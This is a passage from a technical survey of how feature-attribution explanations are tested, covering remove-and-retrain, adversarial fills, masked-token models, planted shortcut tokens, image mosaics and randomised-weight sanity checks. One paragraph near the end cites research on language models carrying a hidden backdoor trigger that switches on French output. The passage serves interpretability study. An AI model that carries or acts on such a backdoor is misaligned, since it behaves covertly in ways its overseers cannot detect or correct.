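An older approach is to retrain the classifier on images that contain the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, the replacement should remove the useful information and the new networks should have low accuracy. They used three image collections and trained five networks for each setting.

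Removing pixels at random showed why retraining might help. With 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network was only 0.5% accurate. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on full images. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information, as in the similar experiment by Carter and colleagues.

Hooker and colleagues also built a test with a known answer, in which only 4 of 16 features contained information about the label. They ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features in this order without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

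On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did worse than a single gradient map.

The maps explain the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of new ones. Hooker and colleagues admit this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose two features always carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first feature highest, but when that feature is removed, a new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues suggest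 removing more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. That would show that the features were redundant, but not which one the original network used.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the networks retrained for ROAR can also use the positions of the removed pixels as clues. This can keep accuracy high after removal, so a map may get a bad ROAR score because its outline reveals the class.

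Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores can improve without the explanation improving. They processed finished maps with operations that used neither the network nor the data, and so could not add information about the network's decision, yet the scores often improved. They traced this to a bias towards blurry masks, which they found on three image collections and also in the test that Rong and colleagues designed as a successor to ROAR. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can infer scattered missing pixels from those nearby, but has fewer nearby pixels to use when a mask removes a solid block.

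### Replacing pixels with misleading ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, keep the original network and change the fill. They make an adversarial copy of each input by applying small changes that push the network towards a mistake. The changes are just large enough that accuracy on the full copies falls to about chance. The test then replaces the chosen features of each input with their values from that input's copy.

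They compared this fill with zeros and with values interpolated from neighbouring features, on images, audio and recordings of brain activity. For each fill, they replaced between 5% and 50% of the features, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the replacements should reduce the model's performance a lot in the first case and little in the second.

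The table shows averages for three image collections and three networks. "Damage" is the accuracy lost when the top-ranked pixels are replaced first, as a share of the accuracy lost when every pixel is replaced. "Survival" is the share of that accuracy that remains when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first. The gap is the difference between the two accuracy curves on the same scale. Higher is better in all three columns.

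| Fill | Map | Damage | Survival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| Zero | Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.542 | 0.394 |
| Zero | Random | 0.763 | 0.226 | −0.001 |
| Interpolated | Grad-CAM | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.596 |
| Interpolated | Integrated gradients | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.430 |
| Interpolated | Random | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial | Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.808 | 0.533 |
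| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 0.672 | 0.721 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.000 |

With zeros as the fill, integrated gradients did the most damage, and Grad-CAM did no more than a random ranking. With either of the other fills, Grad-CAM did more damage than integrated gradients. This is probably because scattered zeros disrupt a network more than one solid patch of them, so a damage score based on zeros favours speckled maps.

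Hsieh and colleagues use the random ranking to check the fill. Random scores contain no information about the network, so the gap should be zero. On images, zeros pass this check as well as the adversarial fill does, even though zeros produce the misleading damage scores. The check distinguishes the fills better on other data. The random gap rose to 0.126 with zeros for time windows in brain recordings and to 0.088 with interpolation for audio spectrograms, but it never exceeded 0.003 with the adversarial fill.

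They also checked whether the two orders of removal ranked the explanation methods similarly. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.62 for zeros, 0.49 for the adversarial fill and 0.76 for interpolation. The adversarial fill had the highest correlation in 30 of the 48 combinations of data, network and type of feature, but interpolation had the highest on all three ImageNet networks. Hsieh and colleagues warn that agreement between the rankings doesn't prove that a fill is unbiased, since interpolation may leave useful information in place under both orders.

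The adversarial fill also favors certain rankings, as the linear model shows. If each feature can move by at most ε, the most damaging change to a feature lowers the output by ε times the size of its weight, so the best ranking uses only the size of the weight and ignores the input. The results for audio and brain recordings fit this. In four of the five comparisons, the winning method under the adversarial fill ranked features by gradient size, without multiplying by the input.

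Small adversarial changes leave the content of a photograph in place, so the test measures how easily changing certain pixels misleads the network rather than how much the network relies on them. The two are related, but a network could depend heavily on a feature that small changes hardly affect.

On images, the top methods were also too close to rank. Under the adversarial fill, a variant of Grad-CAM came first with a gap of 0.538, compared with 0.533 for Grad-CAM itself, but results varied by about 0.1 between datasets and networks.

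### Correcting the network's output

Another approach accepts the unusual images and corrects the network's response to them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, masking shifted the predictions towards "healthy". They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs.

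Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adds one linear layer after its class scores. From the scores for a randomly masked input, the layer learns to predict the class the network chose for the complete input. The bias depends on how much is missing, so they recommend a separate layer for each level of masking. On medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the network did, with much less computation. On the brain scans, it also helped LIME and a related method, SHAP, find features that preserved the prediction.

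This is good evidence that a simple correction can remove much of the shift. But the measure compares only the overall frequency of each class. If half of the scans show tumours and masking swapped every prediction, the frequencies would stay the same, so the measured bias would be zero.

The training target is also questionable for a deletion test, because the layer learns to recover the original prediction whatever the mask has removed. If a mask covers the whole tumour, the original prediction is no longer the right response to what remains. Random masks may rarely cover the whole tumour, but a deletion test with a faithful map removes it first.

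### Models that know what a missing word is

The remaining reply is to train the model on masked inputs from the beginning, so that its training covers inputs with parts removed and no substitute network is needed. Hase and colleagues did this for explanations of a fixed length. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended it to any amount of masking. While fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, they left half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the tokens at random. RoBERTa's original training had hidden only about 15%.

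The same researchers then tested nine explanation methods on 16 text datasets. The test masks the highest-ranked tokens, re-ranks the rest, and repeats until every token is masked. Re-ranking matters because a second copy of the evidence may become important only after the first is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if the classifier performs worse than it does when tokens are masked at random.

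The masks chosen by an explanation are not random, so they could still be unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the model's internal activations on texts masked this way with those on randomly masked texts. This check can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out. In their results, methods that mask tokens to measure importance were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs had previously hurt the masking methods, although these methods also resemble the test more closely than gradients do, and one of them searches directly for the masking order with the best test score.

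*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to a model's entire training. Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model, learns by restoring masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Each block of text gets its own masking rate, from none to all, so the model learns that a mask token means nothing is known at that position. The paper formally requires explanations to rely only on alterations used in the model's training.

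Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison covers all of its interpretability features, including a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, so it doesn't isolate masking's effect on performance.

The paper defines a token's importance as the change in the output when the mask token replaces it, a kind of removal the model was trained on. But Guide Labs calculates the scores using integrated gradients along a path from the mask token's embedding to the word's. Only the two ends of this path are states the model was trained on, although the paper describes the path as running through such states. In training, a position holds either a word or a mask, never a mixture such as 30% word and 70% mask. The scores can therefore depend on how the model responds to inputs unlike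 those in its training.

Guide Labs also did not test whether the token scores are faithful. Its four interpretability measures all concern the concepts: whether the model detects them, whether they account for its output, whether the labelled ones are separate from the rest, and whether they match related words. A deletion test with the mask token as the fill would suit this model well, because every altered text would resemble its training data.

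A familiar fill also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. A model trained to restore hidden words is good at guessing them. If a review calls a film "superb and magnificent", masking "superb" leaves a gap that the model can fill with another word of praise, so the output may hardly change. Similarly, the husky classifier's answer can stay the same when a generator repaints the snow. This makes it hard to tell whether the model ignores a word or can infer it, even when the fill itself doesn't disrupt the model.

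## Planted words and composed images

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by planting a feature in the training data. They arrange the data so that a classifier can succeed only by using that feature, confirm that the classifier uses it, and then check whether an explanation ranks it first. The wolf and husky study came close to this, but researchers could not tell from its photographs whether the classifier relied on snow or on a light background. Sarpong and Commey point out that a planted feature gives controlled evidence of what the model relies on, which human annotations alone can't provide.

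### Tokens that decide the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which did not occur in the original texts. They used three rules, which they call shortcuts:

- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
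- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the first one gives the label.

Each synthetic example was a real text with the tokens inserted at random positions and the label that the rule required. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-token rules, some real texts also received one of the tokens but kept their original labels, so that a single token would not be enough to determine the label.

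Two checks support the answer key. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data averaged more than 99.9% accuracy and never scored below 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so the other words did not help. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules.

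Keeping real texts in the training data also prevents the model from learning only one of the two planted words. A model trained only on synthetic texts could learn that "#1" means label 1 and treat everything else as label 0, so an explanation of label 0 would have nothing to highlight. In the mixed data, a text without "#1" might be an ordinary positive review, so the model has to recognise "#0" as well.

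Bastings and colleagues used two metrics, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear in the top k places of the ranking, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find them all. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9. Moving the ninth-ranked token up to third place improves the rank to 3 but leaves the precision at 0.5.

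### Four methods on two networks

The test covered an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and BERT, a language model that processes all the words together. The texts were single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that might be toxic.

The table gives the precision of one version of each method. A token's gradient is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and "gradient" here means the length of that vector, which has no sign. IG uses 1,000 steps and the mask token as its baseline, except on the LSTM, where the baseline is the "unknown word" token. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts, in which the "unknown word" token replaces the removed words. A random ranking scores 0.10 or less in every case.

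| Texts and shortcut | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, gradient × input | LSTM, IG | LSTM, LIME | BERT, gradient | BERT, gradient × input | BERT, IG | BERT, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST2, in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
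| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Comments, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Comments, in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

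The plain gradient is almost perfect for BERT but usually finds only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. Gradient × input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy. Even on the same network, a method that works for a simple rule may fail on a slightly harder one. For the LSTM on the long reviews, gradient × input falls from 1.00 with a single token to 0.35 with a token in context.

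In that last case, its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking. One of the two tokens must often have ended up near the bottom, probably because it had strongly negative credit. That credit could describe the model correctly, because in an ordered pair that begins with "#0", the later "#1" may still push the score towards label 1. A method with signed credits would then rank "#1" low, which the metrics count as a mistake, and a method with unsigned credits can't make this mistake. This does not explain why gradient × input failed on BERT, since it failed there with single tokens too.

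Precision also depends on how a method is set up. When Bastings and colleagues reduced BERT's gradient vectors to single scores by averaging their entries instead of taking the L2 norm, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancelled out. For LIME on BERT, increasing the number of altered texts from 100 to 1,000 raised precision on single tokens in the comments from 0.67 to 0.98, and increasing it to 3,000 added little.

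How LIME removed words made a moderate difference to its precision. Averaged over BERT's nine tests, precision was 0.83 when the "unknown word" token replaced them, 0.78 when the mask token did and 0.76 when they were deleted. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the "unknown word" token works better because it appeared in BERT's training on these tasks, whereas the mask token appeared only in its earlier, general training.

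### Eight settings of integrated gradients

Bastings and colleagues ran IG on either the probability or the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They tried each with a baseline of zeros or mask tokens, and with 100 or 1,000 steps. The table shows the precision averaged over the nine tests.

| Output | Baseline | Steps | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | zeros | 100 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
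| Logit | zeros | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Logit | mask token | 100 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Logit | mask token | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Probability | zeros | 100 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Probability | zeros | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Probability | mask token | 100 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Probability | mask token | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The number of steps hardly matters. On BERT, replacing the zero baseline with the mask token raises the average from 0.44 to about 0.66, but only for the logit. On the LSTM, zeros do slightly better than the mask token. The padding token, which Bastings and colleagues also tried, was the worst baseline for BERT, averaging 0.36 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability. These results support Enguehard's argument for the mask token on BERT, but even the best of these settings scores far below the plain gradient, which averages 0.98.

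The chain rule explains why the choice between logit and probability affects IG's ranking of tokens but not the plain gradient's. If p is the probability, its gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. At any one point, this factor is the same for every token, so it can't change their order. IG averages gradients along a path, where the factor varies from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. IG on the probability therefore depends mostly on the part of the path where p is near 0.5.

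With zeros as the baseline, all four settings for BERT had exactly the same precision as gradient × input on every test. This is probably because BERT normalises the embeddings soon after looking them up, which removes their overall size. If the path shrinks the whole embedding, including the part that encodes the word's position, an embedding at 30% of full size gives the later layers almost the same numbers as the full embedding. The output then stays nearly constant along the path, and every gradient points in the same direction as the gradient at the text. Averaging more gradients therefore adds nothing, and IG does not in effect compare the text with an absence of words.

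### Bird photographs with random labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made a set of images in which they knew which features predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered only the images with the positive label, in one of five ways: blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. A network that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average.

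The random labels are essential because a feature can match the label perfectly without being the only one that the network uses. Earlier researchers combined images of dogs and birds with backgrounds that always agreed with the label, and expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together.

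Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, nearly all of the credit should fall in the region that the alteration can affect, but no method did this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, with other test photographs as its baselines. It placed 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would place 40% there.

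This is a stricter measure than precision among the top-ranked words, because faint credit over a large area adds up. Suppose a watermark covers 10% of an image and each of its pixels gets five times as much credit as a pixel elsewhere. A viewer would see the watermark clearly in the saliency map, yet it gets only 36% of the credit. The shares therefore don't show how often a person would overlook the artefact.

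Other results don't depend on the exact share. As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share should rise. Only SHAP on watermarks showed this rise consistently. SHAP also gave more credit to large watermarks than to small ones, although people most need help finding small artefacts.

#### Partial reliance

Zhou and colleagues then made the birds partly informative by keeping each original label with probability r. Shapley values give the alteration's minimum share of the accuracy gain. For a perfect network, the alteration alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5. The birds alone allow an accuracy of at most r, so adding the alteration to them raises accuracy by at least 1 − r. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least 1.5 − r. This minimum share is 100% when r = 0.5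 and 70% when r = 0.8.

SHAP attributed less to watermarks as r rose, as expected, but its attributions to the other alterations did not follow this pattern. This mismatch is weaker evidence of a fault than the results with random labels, because the formula divides up the network's accuracy over a whole dataset, while a saliency map explains its output on one image.

#### When the missing watermark is the evidence

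A network can classify an image as negative because it lacks a watermark, so Zhou and colleagues count credit in every place where an alteration could have appeared. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, the network may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty, and credit on that edge would then be correct.

The saliency maps were often better at identifying the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when there is none. Methods that remove parts of an image have a further difficulty. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one.

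Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar gap inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used pairs of texts that differed in a known way to study features that a second network had extracted from the model's activity. They measured the chance that a feature affected by the change would score higher than an unaffected one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.792 when they inserted a sentiment signal and 0.520 when they deleted one.

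#### The same network trained eleven times

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over eleven training runs.

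In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over eleven runs, the average share of attention on these articles was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One network put all its attention on them, which on its own would have looked like a success for attention. Bastings and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so small differences in their results could also be due to chance variation in training.

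Networks that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better on the simple version. With one exception, their selections were close to the best possible for the number of words they had to select. On the harder version, they selected almost only articles, but these included some unrelated to the label, especially in one of the two types of network, and they missed some that matched the label.

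### Four photographs in one image

The mosaic test needs no retraining. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two from a target class and two from other classes. They explained an existing network's score for the target class and measured precision, the share of all positive credit that falls on the two target photographs. Earlier work had introduced this measure as the Focus score, and its chance level is 0.5.

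Some methods also give negative credit, which should fall on the other two photographs. Specificity, one of the measures added for these methods, is the share of credit on those photographs that is negative. The main test ran ResNet50 and VGG11 on 10,000 mosaics, ten for each ImageNet class.

LIME had the highest average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth highest on VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first. No method averaged 0.6 for specificity on ResNet50. IG scored close to 0.5 on most measures, although its precision was above chance on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues describe its maps as mostly noise that seems stronger on the relevant photographs.

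A map can score near 0.5 and still clearly favour the right photographs, because the measures add up positive and negative credit separately. Suppose IG gives the cats +60 and −50 and the cars +50 and −60. Precision and specificity are both 60/110, or 0.55, but the totals are +10 for the cats and −10 for the cars, which separates them correctly. Kapishnikov and colleagues had already found that sums over regions can be reliable when credits for single pixels are not. Low mosaic scores are therefore a fair reason to criticise IG's maps pixel by pixel, but they don't show that its total credit favours the wrong photographs.

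The test relies on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. This assumption fails for two breeds of Swiss mountain dog, because each breed's photographs contain much of the evidence for the other. Precision was much lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars, and the ranking of the methods became unstable. On a scale where 1 means that the methods rank identically on every mosaic and 0 means that the rankings are random, the rankings for ResNet50 scored 0.88 for cats and cars, 0.71 for the main test and 0.25 for the dogs.

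The network also has to recognise the target class. ResNet50 ranked the class with two photographs first in 63% of the main mosaics, but VGG11 in only 35%, so a low score on VGG11 might reflect the network's failure to recognise the class rather than a bad explanation. The test also checks only which photograph receives the attribution, so a map that highlighted a single pixel of one cat would score perfectly.

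*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) removes the main assumption by changing the network. In its strictest test, DiFull, each photograph passes through the image-processing layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. Pixels in the other photographs can't affect the score, so any credit they receive must be wrong. The test is somewhat less realistic, though, because the divided network differs from the one people want to explain. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a companion test, DiPart, as more natural but only partly able to control which photographs matter.

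### From a planted word to scattered evidence

A method that removes one word at a time should easily find a planted token, because that token is the only evidence for the label. The same method can miss both "superb" and "magnificent" when either is enough for the label, because removing one leaves the other. A method that fails to find a planted token has a serious fault, but a method that succeeds could still fail on ordinary texts, where evidence is often redundant and spread over many words.

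Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a clue that the model used only in part, which made it more like ordinary evidence. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name (the "good" name) appeared only in positive reviews and another's (the "bad" name) only in negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy (%) on test reviews with different names inserted.

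| Reviews | "Good" name | Original name | "Bad" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, a misleading name made the model misclassify the review every time. Even a name that matched the label in only 80% of cases reduced accuracy by 4 points.

The model relied only partly on the "bad" name. It still classified 54.3% of the positive reviews correctly with the name in them, so other words must often have outweighed it, and a faithful explanation of those predictions need not rank it first. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted the "bad" name in one copy of each and a random name in another, and checked whether the methods gave the "bad" name a higher score than the random one.

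LIME and a new method both separated the two kinds of name better than IG did. The new method traces each token's contribution through the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) that most favour a label. It had an advantage over LIME, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after finding the heads that respond to planted names in this same model. However, LIME needed 3,000 runs of the model for each text, while the new method needed one.

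*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also varied the strength of its shortcuts. Across 100 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, SHAP gave the planted words less credit on average as their connection with the label weakened. A faithful method should do this, but the average doesn't show whether the credit was right in any one review.

Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares IG scores with the measured effect of altering tokens in responses from two recent reasoning models, one Gemma and one DeepSeek. In samples of ten responses per model, the two measures agreed less when the comparison included every token. The paper's tentative explanation is that most tokens have such low scores that noise dominates them. A planted-token test would miss this weakness because it checks only for one or two tokens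 with a very large effect.

A planted cause can also mislead when its effects are easy to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a particular behaviour, here involving French. A late-layer feature can get high gradient attribution because it helps produce the French output, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. These are internal features, but the same confusion could arise with words in the prompt if one word starts a behaviour and another only helps carry it out.

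*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares its method for vision-language models with seven others on six sets of visual problems. It uses insertion and deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, so its results depend on how the model responds to missing evidence and can't be checked against a planted feature.

### Words that a language model gives as its reasons

People can also ask a language model which words mattered. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, did this with four open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral) of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model first classified a text and, if its answer was correct, listed the words or passages that supported it.

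The table compares these selections, called rationales, with those of human annotators. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Text and question | Kappa, range over the four models |
|---|---|
| English film reviews: positive or negative? | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime? | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical or sexual violence? | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions? | 0.19–0.27 |
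| News: abuse of vulnerability? | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence for or against claims about the climate | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement, which measures plausibility, was higher where a few obvious words determine the label, such as "hours" for overtime. On the climate claims, the human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.36, so a model's low score there partly reflects the task's difficulty.

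To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words on the film reviews and two of the news questions and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They also tested two attribution methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They did not test IG. Masking words from the models' own rationales caused the steepest fall over the first 5% to 10% of the text masked, and these rationales were at least as effective as the human ones.

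The comparison with attributions was uneven, however. A rationale is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered it by trial and error, masking next whichever remaining words lowered the model's preference most. They left the attribution rankings as they were. When they masked a model's rationale in random order, the model's preference dropped much less at first. The models did pick out some influential words, but the trial-and-error search found which ones to mask first. The comparison with people is fairer, because the human rationales were ordered the same way.

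LRP also chose formatting tokens more often than people did. Brandl and Eberle examined the top 5% of tokens on the question about abuse of vulnerability. Formatting tokens made up 6% of LRP's choices for Gemma and 32% for Mistral, compared with about 1% to 3% of the choices from people and from the models themselves. The most prominent formatting token was often the marker that opens the text.

This may describe the computation accurately, since the models need that marker for their internal processing, but it does little to show which part of the article supported the answer. The marker is present whatever the answer is, so it can't on its own explain why the model chose "yes" over "no". Planting a decisive word in these articles would show whether LRP still ranks it above the other words, or whether the relevance assigned to formatting obscures it.

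## Scrambled networks: the same check on images and on text

Planting a feature requires training a new classifier. A weaker check, which works on any network, is to destroy what the network has learned and compute its saliency maps again. If the maps stay the same, they can't have depended on the training, however sensible they look. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two versions of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

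The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and adding one layer or block at a time until it reaches the input. At each stage, the researchers compute a new map for the same image and compare it with the original map.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. A large network can memorise shuffled labels, so Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it was over 95% accurate on the training images, though it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

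An edge detector shows why the check is needed. It traces outlines in the picture without using a classifier, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. Viewers may accept it as an explanation because the outlines surround the object they expected the network to use.

### The first results

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on MNIST digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed. On an X-ray used to estimate a child's age, its maps for a trained network and for one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

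Results for IG depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird's outline was still visible in the map after they scrambled several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the credits, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three designers of IG, had already replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about*. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and IG with a black baseline gives those pixels zero credit for any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two maps even if all the other values are random. If two lists of random positive numbers have the same half of their entries set to zero, their rank correlation exceeds 0.8.

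Sundararajan and Taly therefore compared only the pixels that were not black. Still ignoring signs, they found that the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying one image by each of two unrelated lists of random numbers gave products with almost the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity seems to have come from the image.

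### How the picture gets into the map

IG's multiplier, the difference between the input and the baseline, doesn't depend on the network's weights, so scrambling them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an image has a bright pixel with value 0.9 and a dim one with value 0.1, and the baseline is black. The gradients below are invented.

| Network | Average gradients | Credits | Share of credit, ignoring signs |
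|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2, 3 | 1.8, 0.3 | 86%, 14% |
| Scrambled | −3, 2 | −2.7, 0.2 | 93%, 7% |

The trained network is more sensitive to the dim pixel, and the scrambled network is more sensitive to the bright one. But if a heatmap shows only the size of the credits, it looks like the image for both networks, with one bright pixel and one dim pixel. The signs of the credits show the change, because the bright pixel supports the class in the trained network and counts against it in the scrambled one.

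### Inception on photographs, BERT on film reviews

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They ran IG with and without the multiplier on an Inception image classifier and on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST2 film reviews. They scrambled both networks from the output down.

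For images, their main measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness and pattern of small patches at the same position in two maps. For text, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of credits point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also computed rank correlations for both.

| Network and measure | IG with the multiplier | IG without it |
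|---|---|---|
| Inception, structural similarity | substantial similarity remains | about half as much |
| Inception, rank correlation | near 0 | near 0 |
| BERT, cosine similarity | median near 0 | median near 0 |
| BERT, rank correlation | median near 0 | median near 0 |

On photographs, IG maps without the multiplier looked random from the third stage of scrambling, while those with it still showed the picture. When the researchers shuffled the labels of MNIST, the digit again remained visible only in maps with the multiplier, and the others looked random.

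Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested eight methods on images, leaving out the multiplier where a method had one. Every method that used ordinary backpropagation responded to the scrambling, including DeepLIFT, which compares neurons' activations with their values on a baseline. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM have no multiplier, so a multiplier can't explain why they failed to respond. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input.

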